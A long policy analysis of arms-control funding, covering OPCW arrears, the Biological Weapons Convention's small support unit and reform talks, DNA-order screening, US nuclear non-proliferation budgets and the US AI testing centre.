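Some of the criticism has come from people who want Washington to be tougher on weapons proliferation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, takes a hard line on Iran and Russia. In October its analyst Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, contrasted the funding limits with the State Department's own praise for two leading non-proliferation agencies, presumably the OPCW and the IAEA, which it had credited with directly advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability". Koblentz and his co-signatories, whom Erath describes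 as coming from across the political spectrum, also appealed to American security interests and pointed out that a Republican-controlled Senate had ratified the convention in 1997.

These critics have a strong case, because a government worried about chemical weapons gains little by stopping the people who are destroying them. The arrears also give Washington's opponents an easy argument. On 24 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the United States of "crippling the world's chemical weapons watchdog" (Business Standard, *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues*, 2026). A week earlier he had denied media reports that Iran was planning a chemical attack on Washington, so he had good reason to change the subject.

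John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which published the September letter, thinks that the OPCW was "caught in general skepticism about international organizations". This is the most likely explanation. In January 2026 the administration announced that it was ending support for 66 international bodies, which Rubio called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to i24NEWS's *Trump Administration cuts funding to 66 international organizations*. Washington has treated the OPCW less harshly, remaining a member and paying part of its dues. But it has expressed a similar concern about the OPCW's value for money, and it has also paid the IAEA and the United Nations late.

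There is no public sign that the United States withheld the money to spend it on AI or biotechnology. American officials mentioned neither subject in the 2025 budget statement, in their reported comment on the arrears or in the reported announcement about the 66 bodies, though they could have weighed such a choice in private.

AI came up at the OPCW's conference in November 2025, though not as a competitor for OPCW funding. Kiyaei and Roul (2025), speaking for civil society groups in *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asked the OPCW to address chemical threats that AI might make worse. That would give the inspectorate more work and probably raise its costs.

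### Losing capacity without a decision

The OPCW's work could stop without any member proposing to shrink the organisation. Members had already adopted a two-year plan for more chemical weapons monitoring, under which verification spending was due to rise by 3% in 2027 and industry inspections by 15%. The Executive Council took its decision on the draft 2027 budget on 7 October, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, while most of the US dues were still unpaid.

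The money ran out anyway because one member owes more than a fifth of the budget and the reserve is only about half that amount. Once the reserve is gone, the OPCW has to cut spending quickly. It cannot shed most of its salaries and building costs within a few weeks, but it can cancel flights, equipment orders and deployments, so inspections and missions tend to stop first.

The United States could leave the OPCW without enough money to operate and still vote on its budget. It would lose its vote only once its arrears reached two years of dues, or about €35 million, and its arrears for 2026 alone are about €14 million.

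A larger reserve would give the OPCW more time. The reserve would need at least €17.6 million, about twice the present target, to cover a whole year of missing US dues, and more to cover other late payments. As at the IAEA, the members would have to fund it, and those that pay on time might reasonably object to covering for those that do not. Without a larger reserve, the continuity of the OPCW's inspections would depend on when the United States decides to pay.

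## The biological weapons treaty office and newer biosecurity monitoring

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, nearly as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors. Its Implementation Support Unit has four regular posts. Most of the newer monitoring of biological risks has developed outside the treaty, at companies that make DNA, in public-health laboratories and at non-profits. The unit is so small that cutting its budget could not have paid for this work. It is less clear whether the newer efforts can do what a biological inspectorate would have done.

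### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any system for checking compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union, then a permanent member, had run a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty.

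The treaty's members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a binding protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal ended the talks even though several delegations wanted to continue. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for CBW Events, thinks the work could have gone on under a different decision rule.

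The American objection had some technical basis. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with a plant's records. Bacteria multiply, so an inspector would learn little from the quantity in a freezer, and a factory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. The convention's "general purpose criterion", described in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), also prohibits everything relevant unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, but it also means that an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intends to do with its stocks.

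Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year in place of inspections. They report on their research centres, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and any past weapons work, but nobody is responsible for checking the reports. The most reports submitted in one year is 113, from about 60% of members, and 108 members had reported by mid-September 2025.

### The unit's staff and the 2017 cash crisis

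The unit's fourth post exists only for 2023 to 2027. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern from the unit, so donors presumably pay for at least one person beyond the four regular posts. Voluntary contributions also pay for experts from developing countries to come to Geneva. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU sponsored 33 of them for one week of talks in August 2026.

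The Biological Weapons Convention's entire budget, including meetings, was $1,109,500 in 2017. Even if it has doubled since then, it would be less than 3% of the OPCW's planned spending for 2026.

The unit nearly ran out of money in 2017. On 21 March the ambassadors of Russia, Britain and the United States, the three countries that hold the treaty's official texts, wrote to the other members that there was only enough money to extend the unit's staff contracts to the end of April, and that the annual meeting in December might not take place. Members owed $379,557 at the end of February, about a third of the year's budget, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). Some of the debts dated from 2001.

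Brazil owed about $298,000, or 78.6% of the total. It had paid late, in part or not at all in every year since 2001 except 2011. Most of the other debts were small, with 107 countries owing less than $1,000 each and 51 of those owing less than $100. The United States had overpaid by $249,491, which helped to hide how little the other members had paid for the current year.

The debts became an emergency when new accounting rules barred the UN from renewing a contract or holding a meeting until it had the cash. The UN's new software also made it very hard to move money between budget lines, so the unit could have money for interpreters at the December meeting and still be unable to pay salaries in May. The unit had no reserve of its own and could not draw on the UN's, although it sits inside a UN office.

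Some payments then arrived, and the UN extended the contracts to the end of the year, according to a follow-up on The Trench. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* reports that members set up a working capital fund in December 2018, when meetings were again at risk of cancellation. Contributions to the fund are voluntary. By 2023 the convention's finances had improved, which BWPP attributed partly to the fund and partly to better payment.

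Members have since had little chance to examine the accounts together. Russia has objected every year since 2023 to how observers take part in the annual meeting, which has kept members from adopting rules of procedure. At the December 2025 meeting, the chair drew attention to a report on the convention's finances, but the meeting closed on the first of its three planned days. Members have not properly discussed the budget or the unit's annual report at these meetings since the 2022 Review Conference, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

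### What the working group wants to add

The same Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate includes verification, a subject members had avoided since 2001. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, contains most of the mechanisms still under negotiation. Delegates have revised it many times, so the details below combine that draft with their 2026 changes.

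| Proposal | Task | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology mechanism | Review new research and advise members, through a large group of experts and a committee of up to 25 | Dues for the committee; dues and donations for temporary groups |
| Cooperation and assistance mechanism | Select and support projects such as laboratory training and disease detection | A voluntary fund; dues for the steering group's yearly meeting |
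| Working group on compliance and verification | Develop possible checks, including visits to sites and investigations | The convention's regular budget |
| Larger support unit | Serve the new bodies and run a shared online portal | Dues, with donations to set up the portal |

The compliance group would discuss mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate suspected violations, and whether the treaty needs its own organisation, but none of this would create an inspectorate. The group would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032. Some delegates argued in December 2025 that even if members began negotiating a legal text immediately, a new organisation would be a decade or more away.

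The science mechanism would come sooner and might be more useful in the short run. Members now review new research mainly at conferences held every five years. Under terms that delegates provisionally agreed in August 2026, the larger expert group would report every year. Temporary groups could study a single subject and meet at less than 60 days' notice if their members agreed. An annual report on gene editing or AI would give governments a shared account of the science, though they would still have to decide what to do about it.

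Developing countries care most about the assistance mechanism. The convention promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and many regard this as what they get in return for joining. Delegates have drafted the science and assistance mechanisms to match each other closely, because some members insist on equal prominence for both. A government that wants verification therefore has to accept an assistance fund as well.

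Under the draft, the unit would also continue until members decided otherwise, so a deadlocked Review Conference could no longer close it by failing to renew it. Members would adopt five-year budgets with a 5% margin for unexpected costs, and a member that had not paid for three years could be offered a payment plan. The target for the reserve would rise to a full year's costs, whereas the OPCW's reserve covers about a tenth of its budget. Such a high target is realistic only because the convention costs so little, and the reserve would still depend on donations.

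### The price of the package

The cost of expanding the unit is still uncertain. The October draft would increase its staff from four posts to seven, but in February 2026 delegates left the number of new posts blank pending agreement on the unit's tasks. If each post costs $200,000 to $250,000 a year, a plausible range for UN professional staff in Geneva, three more posts would add $600,000 to $750,000 a year. A country paying 22% of the bill would owe at most $165,000 a year for them.

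Meetings would add to this. The draft suggests 20 days a year for the compliance group, compared with 15 for the present working group, and the science committee needs its own sessions. For comparison, the unit estimated in 2017 that the annual meetings of 2017–2020 would cost $208,100, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*.

CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) reports that many delegations were struggling to get approval at home for higher dues, even though these sums are small for most governments. The same pressure shaped the assistance fund, which India recalled was first meant to come from dues but became voluntary in the search for consensus. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund, while South Africa said its financial rules make dues easier to pay than donations. Another argument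 against using dues was that members would have to set the fund's budget by consensus, which would probably keep it low.

Members of the treaty disagree about who may give to the voluntary fund. The October draft would have let foundations and companies contribute, and those that gave at least 20% of the target could have observed the steering group. In August 2026 the United States objected to accepting money from anyone who is not a member of the treaty. All the other delegations that spoke wanted a wider range of donors. The American position would exclude foundations and the European Union, which has supported the treaty's work since 2006. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

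Guthrie suggests judging the mechanism by whether it attracts money that would not otherwise have been available. This is a sensible test, because if governments only send their existing projects through a new committee, its meetings will cost money without adding any assistance. Guthrie noticed that delegates rarely asked how to design the fund to attract more money.

### The talks before the December session

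By the end of 2025, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report. The share reached 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% in August, counting text agreed only in informal talks. All of the agreed text is provisional, because any delegation can withdraw its consent if the whole package fails.

The remaining text contains the hardest questions. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, and they regard economic sanctions as contrary to the treaty. Exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. Members also disagree about whether the annual meeting can take decisions between Review Conferences and whether the new bodies must work by consensus. If consensus is required, a single country could block the new bodies, as Russia has blocked the annual meeting.

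Iran and Russia have raised the most general objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures and wanted to remove language on geographical and gender balance among the experts. It similarly objected to a passage on gender in the OPCW's budget decision.

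The working group's tenth and last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If delegates adopt the report, the 2027 Review Conference can set up the new bodies, though governments may reopen the text there. If they fail, the next chance could be years away. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned in August that without one "the whole process risks imploding", as quoted in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates have begun to discuss privately moving the work to a different forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigations and scientific advice could be organised under it, but it does not promise assistance to developing countries, which would therefore have less reason to agree.

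### Screening orders for DNA

While diplomats argued over verification, some of the many companies that make DNA to order began screening the sequences customers send them. Software compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a suspicious match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. The danger of mail-order DNA became widely known after researchers at the University of Alberta used fragments of it to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. They published the work in 2018.

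Gene synthesis companies pay for most of the screening of orders themselves. Several large ones formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to screen, but screening adds costs and delays that competitors can avoid by skipping it. Screening can also fail. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

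The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers free software for screening synthetic DNA orders and works on common standards, aiming to make screening cheaper and more uniform. The Nuclear Threat Initiative developed the idea in its biological programme and launched IBBIS as a separate organisation in Geneva in 2024. The same programme helped create an index of countries' readiness for epidemics. IBBIS depends largely on foundation grants and has no power to inspect companies or require them to screen.

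Governments have influenced screening more through purchasing rules than through spending. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from companies that screen. In May 2025, soon after it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. A binding rule would probably do more than a larger grant to IBBIS, because suppliers can choose not to use free software.

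### Pathogen surveillance and national budgets

Genetic sequencing can also detect a pathogen after it has begun to spread. A laboratory sequences the genetic material in a sample from a patient, an aircraft's toilets or a city's sewage. Most programmes look for known diseases, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so in principle it can detect a virus nobody was looking for, including an engineered one. It is expensive because most of the material it reads is harmless.

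In the United States, public health budgets fund most biosecurity monitoring. In 2021, the Biden administration set aside a one-off $1.7 billion of pandemic relief money for sequencing. The president's budget request for 2026 would have cut funding for the national wastewater monitoring system, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

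BioWatch, a Department of Homeland Security programme that dates from 2003, is designed to detect deliberate biological attacks. It collects air samples in more than 30 urban areas, and laboratories test them for a short list of likely weapons. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost at about $80 million a year. That is roughly 70 times the Biological Weapons Convention's budget for 2017. BioWatch has well-known weaknesses: staff have to collect the filters by hand, results can take more than a day, and the system cannot detect an agent that is not on its list.

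Britain's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 refers to spending of about £1.5 billion a year across government, which covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together. In June 2025 the government announced a further £1 billion for the animal-disease laboratories at Weybridge. This is a large increase in biosecurity spending, but it mainly pays for protection against diseases such as foot-and-mouth and bird flu, so it would be misleading to count it as money for monitoring weapons.

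The overlap is still useful because a hospital laboratory that quickly identifies an unfamiliar virus will help whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. But a health ministry under pressure will choose sites and tests based on ordinary disease, and it can cut surveillance when a pandemic fades even if no one has concluded that biological weapons are less dangerous.

### AI and biological design

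AI adds to the work of both screeners and diplomats. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses cannot infect people. At the opening of the August 2026 session, the chair of the treaty's working group cited reports of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between new capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

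AI can change a toxin's sequence so that screening software no longer recognises it, while probably keeping the toxin's function. A team led by Microsoft tested this on computers, without making any of the proteins, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Some screening tools missed many of the redesigned toxins. The team then worked with the tools' developers on updates, after which the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. IBBIS controls access to the study's sensitive data. Screening can therefore adapt, but the tests and updates need continued funding. Government institutes and AI companies also test whether models could help a user make a weapon.

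The United States has proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention. President Trump announced the idea at the UN in September 2025, and in December American officials held an event on it in Geneva, attended by the State Department's under secretary for arms control. Many aspects were still unresolved, according to Guthrie. AI might help to find discrepancies in members' annual reports, trade records or scientific publications. It could not force a government to declare a secret laboratory or admit inspectors. Those powers would have to come from the kind of agreement that the working group is trying to prepare.

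### Where the newer efforts stop

The newer biosecurity efforts mostly fill gaps that treaty members never allowed the treaty office to fill. The office has never had the authority to check DNA orders or test sewage samples, and a larger budget would not have changed that. The newer bodies also did not need the office's money, because companies, health ministries and foundations pay for them. None of these funders could have redirected the office's dues.

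DNA synthesis screening and disease surveillance are poor substitutes for inspections of states. A government with its own DNA synthesisers does not need to order from a company that might refuse. Sequencing may show that a virus is unusual, and sometimes that someone has altered it, but seldom who released it. Screening and surveillance are better suited to stopping a small group or limiting the damage from an outbreak than to finding a state programme before anyone uses its weapons.

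Newer biosecurity monitoring depends on the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect. The convention obliges every member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, which gives governments a legal reason to require screening. The links to the treaty's office are looser and mostly involve people and advice. Piers Millett, the first head of IBBIS, used to work there, and the proposed science mechanism would give specialists in screening and sequencing a regular way to inform governments.

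If one of these systems detected a suspicious outbreak, the options for following it up would still be weak. A government could go to the Security Council, where a permanent member might use its veto, or ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons. The Secretary-General can call on a list of experts and laboratories, but has no permanent team of inspectors and no general right to search for unused weapons.

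## The US nuclear non-proliferation budget

The US government spends far more on its own non-proliferation programmes than it pays to any treaty body. Congress gave the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account $2,367 million for fiscal 2026, more than four times the IAEA's regular budget. The total has hardly changed since 2025, but the administration's request for 2027 would cut the programme that secures nuclear and radioactive material by 26% and raise spending on nuclear counterterrorism and emergencies by 29%. In 2025 Congress transferred $185 million from the account to nuclear weapons work.

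### What the account pays for

Only part of the account pays for monitoring. Much of the rest pays for removing dangerous material, guarding it or preparing for an attack. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes each programme's work and the administration's reasons for changing its funding.

Material Management and Minimization reduces the amount of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium in civilian hands. Many research reactors were built to run on highly enriched uranium, which can also fuel a bomb, and the programme converts them to less dangerous fuel. By the end of fiscal 2025 it had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and medical isotope plants. Its teams can also take mobile equipment to a foreign site, package the uranium or plutonium and ship it out. Some of the work now serves American industry, and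 in 2027 the programme plans to have scrap uranium from a weapons plant turned into as much as 1.5 tonnes of material for advanced reactor fuel.

Global Material Security protects material that stays where it is and helps foreign police catch smugglers. It also replaces radioactive sources with safer machines. Hospitals have long used caesium to irradiate blood, and a terrorist could put that caesium in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Congress wants all caesium blood irradiators in the United States eliminated by the end of 2027. By December 2025 the programme had eliminated 389 of 436.

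Most of the monitoring work falls under two other programmes. Nonproliferation and Arms Control helps the IAEA with safeguards, including the effort to determine what is left of Iran's nuclear programme. It also develops ways to verify future arms treaties and carries out about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications a year. The research and development programme builds satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, improves methods for detecting small underground tests, and looks for signs of foreign weapons production.

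The account also funds Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response, whose specialists would find and disable a stolen or improvised nuclear device. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) notes that the NNSA's emergency team provided security for the 2026 football World Cup.

### Large changes within a flat total

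The figures below are in cash terms. The first two columns show what Congress enacted and the third what the president requested.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change, 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | 328 | 328 | 266 | −19% |
| Global Material Security | 492 | 525 | 391 | −26% |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 227 | 212 | 214 | +1% |
| Research and development | 778 | 809 | 819 | +1% |
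| Construction | 40 | 10 | 0 | −100% |
| **Core non-proliferation programmes** | **1,865** | **1,884** | **1,690** | **−10%** |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 531 | 531 | 686 | +29% |
| Contractor pensions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14 | – |
| Money left from earlier years | – | −49 | – | – |
| **Total appropriation** | **2,396** | **2,367** | **2,390** | **+1%** |

The 1% rise in the total is partly an accounting effect. In 2026 Congress provided $2,367 million in new money and told the agency to use $49 million left over from earlier years, so the programmes could spend $2,416 million. The 2027 request includes no leftover money, and $14 million of it is for the pension costs of former laboratory workers, up from almost nothing in 2026. Excluding pensions, planned spending on the programmes falls by $40 million, or nearly 2%. The fall is larger after inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year,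 $2,390 million in 2027 would buy what about $2,250 million bought in 2025.

Most of the cuts fall on guarding and disposing of material. The three budget lines that most closely fit the definition of monitoring are the arms-control programme's monitoring and verification, research on detecting weapons programmes, and research on detecting nuclear explosions. Together they would get $719 million in 2027, up 1% from 2026, or 30% of the account. The total would instead fall by 4% if it included the line for detecting nuclear smuggling, which pays for radiation detectors and police training abroad.

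Funding for monitoring and verification, which pays for much of the American technical help to the IAEA, fell from $118 million in 2025 to $103 million in 2026. The 2027 request would add back only about $1 million, even though the department lists Iran among the main monitoring and verification tasks for that year.

The budget for removing nuclear material from other countries would rise by 83%, from $38 million to $69 million, partly so that teams can remove spent reactor fuel at short notice and partly to treat Norway's remaining highly enriched uranium. The administration therefore still wants to spend more on some threats abroad, particularly those that a single operation can permanently remove.

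### The growth of weapons spending

The same agency maintains and builds American nuclear warheads, and its weapons budget is growing much faster than its non-proliferation budget. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27,441 million for Weapons Activities, 35% more than the $20,378 million Congress enacted for 2026. The increase is nearly three times the whole non-proliferation account. Non-proliferation's share of the agency's budget would fall from 9.9% in 2025 to 7.3% in 2027.

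However, the 35% increase leaves out $3,885 million that a separate tax and spending law gave to weapons work in 2025. The agency expected to commit most of that money in 2026. If it committed all of it that year, weapons programmes would have had $24,263 million, and the 2027 request would be 13% higher. This is still a large increase, and it would make permanent a level of spending that the law had provided only once.

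Non-proliferation's share is falling mainly because of this growth in weapons funding. If Congress had frozen the non-proliferation account at its 2026 level and granted the weapons request in full, the share would have fallen almost as far.

### The $185 million moved in 2025

Changing shares do not show that weapons programmes took money from non-proliferation, but the stopgap law for fiscal 2025 does. Congress had not agreed on regular spending bills, so in March 2025 it passed a law to fund the government for the rest of the year, mostly at 2024 levels. News reports said that the law moved $185 million from non-proliferation to weapons. The enacted figures for the agency's four accounts confirm this:

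| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | 19,108 | 19,293 | +185 |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | 2,581 | 2,396 | −185 |
| Naval Reactors | 1,946 | 1,946 | 0 |
| Federal salaries and expenses | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24,135** | **24,135** | **0** |

Congress did this by setting new levels for two accounts, and it did not need to call the change a transfer. The two changes are hard to explain as unrelated decisions, because one account lost exactly what the other gained, the agency's total stayed the same, and both changes came in a single law that otherwise kept most spending at existing levels.

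The non-proliferation account lost 7% of its budget in 2025, while the weapons account grew by only 1%. The 2026 appropriation was still $214 million below the 2024 level, and the 2027 request is $191 million below it. The administration's budget tables start in 2025, just after the cut, so they make funding look flat.

### Leftover money as a reason for cuts

The administration justifies most of its proposed 2027 cut to Global Material Security on the grounds that Congress gave the programme more for 2026 than the president had requested. The Department of Energy plans to use the extra money to start projects in 2026 and carry them out in 2027, and calls the lower request "sufficient" for all the priority work planned for 2027. It gives this reason for each of the programme's three parts: nuclear security abroad, radioactive sources and smuggling.

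The argument is partly convincing, because Congress places no time limit on spending from this account. The money for 2026 and 2027 averages $458 million a year. That is 7% less than the programme received in 2025, a much smaller drop than 26%.

But the extra 2026 money can be spent only once, so if it were the main reason for the cut, the programme's budget should recover after that money runs out. The administration's longer-term plans do not restore the budget. They include $398 million for the programme in 2028 and $423 million in 2031, which is still 20% below the 2026 level before inflation. Total funding for the core non-proliferation programmes would also be lower in 2031 than in 2026, also before inflation.

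The longer-term plans fit better with another reason the same document gives, that other countries should pay more. The department wants foreign partners to take over running and maintaining American-supplied equipment sooner, and it is asking allies to contribute to projects overseas. It also expects some work to become cheaper. Most seizures of smuggled material happen away from official border crossings, and equipping police to work there costs about a fifth as much as installing the large radiation detectors the programme used to put at borders. Some tasks, such as replacing the caesium blood irradiators, are also nearly finished.

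These are reasonable grounds for some savings, but they justify a cut of a quarter only if the partners will pay. The countries with the weakest security may be the least able to, in which case the United States would be cutting spending at the sites where a theft is most likely.

Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee have objected to a deeper cut that the committee's Republican majority proposed. In their summary, they argue that the bill "leaves Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats". At a hearing in April 2026, senators also questioned the agency about cuts to the non-proliferation budget and staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

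In its own justification, the Department of Energy calls Global Material Security the "away team" and argues that stopping nuclear threats abroad greatly reduces what the country has to spend on them at home. This is also the critics' best argument, because the request cuts that programme by $135 million and adds $154 million for counterterrorism and emergencies, which largely means dealing with threats that were not prevented. A government might still choose this if it thought an attack more likely than before, or if its emergency teams were badly prepared. But emergency response is a poor substitute for prevention, because finding material that may be anywhere is harder than guarding it in a known building.

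### The unfinished 2027 appropriation

Congress has not yet decided on the request. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $2,085 million for non-proliferation, 13% below the request and 12% below the 2026 appropriation. The committee also refused most of the proposed increase for weapons. The same bill would give weapons $22,069 million, which is 20% less than requested but 8% more than in 2026.

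The committee says in its report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the non-proliferation cuts are meant to "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States" and to focus Global Material Security on the work that matters most to national security. This reasoning is close to the administration's case for making partners pay, but the committee would cut deeper.

The two armed services committees backed the full $2,390 million in their authorisation bills, which do not provide money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its spending bill for the Department of Energy on 12 November. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that the draft would give the agency more than the House version, but the comparison covers all four accounts, so the extra money could go mainly to weapons.

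Until Congress agrees, the agency is operating under a stopgap that largely continues 2026 funding and expires on 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that none of the 12 regular spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three, but not the energy bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the three as the bills for agriculture, for military construction and veterans, and for national security and the State Department.

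The delay has so far protected the non-proliferation programmes from the proposed cuts. It has also held back the increase in weapons funding, as Exchange Monitor's *Senate stopgap extends time for fiscal 2027 DOE, NNSA funding decisions* anticipated in August. Congress used the 2025 stopgap, unlike the 2027 one, to move money between non-proliferation and weapons programmes.

The outcome may depend on whether Congress finishes before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another short stopgap so that the new majority can shape the final bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A delay would probably help the non-proliferation account, since House Democrats have already attacked the 12% cut. Democrats would still need some Republican votes in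 the Senate and a Republican president's signature.

### The State Department's new bureau

The State Department negotiates the agreements that much of this technical work supports. Its reorganisation, which Marco Rubio announced on 22 April 2025, changed the standing of arms control more visibly than the budget did. The department merged its Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability and its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation into a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include cyberattacks and the hostile use of AI.

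On 11 July 2025 the department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers based in the United States. The dismissals were spread across the department, so these figures do not measure the loss of arms-control staff. Losing even a few such staff can matter, because few people have negotiated an inspection agreement and new recruits cannot quickly replace them.

The reorganisation merged the two bureaus for older weapons into one and added a bureau for newer threats. This is some evidence of a shift in priorities, since a bureau has its own leadership and a say in the department's internal policy debates. It is weaker evidence that resources moved from older weapons to newer threats, because merging two bureaus can save on managers and support staff without moving any money or experts to another subject. The new bureau's work on cyberattacks also continues work the department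 was already doing.

### Tracing the money to weapons and AI

All of the $185 million that the account lost in 2025 went to nuclear weapons. The cuts proposed for 2027 are harder to trace. Some budget lines in the core programmes would lose a total of about $250 million, but increases in others would bring the net cut down to $194 million.

The cut to plutonium management has the clearest link to weapons. The United States had planned to dilute surplus weapons plutonium and bury it, but President Trump halted most of that programme in May 2025. The budget for managing the plutonium would now fall by $68 million. The department attributes most of this cut to transferring a plutonium-processing operation at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to the weapons programme, which will use it to help make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Most of $68 million is at least $34 million, so between 14% and 27%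 of the $250 million can be traced to weapons.

The agency is ending a construction project for plutonium disposal in South Carolina and plans to give the project's equipment to a nearby pit factory. It also wants to reclassify some of the surplus plutonium as needed for defence. The rest may go to industry as reactor fuel, and 19.7 tonnes have already been identified for this use. These changes don't show up as funding, but together they would redirect equipment and plutonium from permanent disposal to the production of warheads and reactor fuel.

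The $135 million cut from Global Material Security has no named destination. Some of the money has probably gone, in effect, to counterterrorism and emergencies, which is in the same account and has a slightly larger increase. The cut is unlikely to have contributed much to weapons funding, since even the whole $250 million would cover less than 4% of the proposed weapons increase, which depends almost entirely on new money.

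A little of the account goes to AI. One of the counterterrorism programme's tasks for 2027 is to retain nuclear experts who can test the most advanced AI models for information about nuclear and radiological weapons, at a classified level if necessary. This work has no budget line of its own. It shares a 31% increase with several larger tasks, including emergency response, nuclear forensics and the assessment of foreign weapon designs, so its funding may well have risen while funding for other non-proliferation work fell. But its purpose is still to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and it relies on expertise that the older programmes built up.

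Most of the account's other AI spending is for using AI as a tool. Researchers are training models on years of detection data to find signs of secret weapons programmes and to identify nuclear tests faster. Another part of the account helps control exports of advanced chips, and its funding would rise by only 1%.

None of the account's budget lines is for biotechnology, and none pays for CAISI, whose much smaller budget comes through the Commerce Department.

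## The US government's AI testing centre

Congress gives CAISI about $10 million a year, less than 0.5% of what it gives the nuclear non-proliferation account. CAISI's funding stayed the same from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, while AI became a major subject in American politics. President Trump has asked for much more in 2027, but Congress has not yet provided it. Meanwhile, the White House has begun to intervene in the release of powerful AI models, with little help from CAISI, which tests them.

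### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and placed it in NIST, an agency that mostly develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. The leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

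Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and its official purpose changed too. Gates and Szakal (2026) say in *NIST Budget Update* that expanding the centre would speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The latest name, CAISSI, follows the administration's decision to call AI "super intelligence".

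The centre seems to be doing much the same work despite the renaming. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing two people familiar with the centre, reported that it was still testing the most advanced models and doing research, as it had under President Biden. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

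### Testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks

NIST wants the centre to lead American testing of commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The centre also analyses advanced Chinese models and assesses AI progress.

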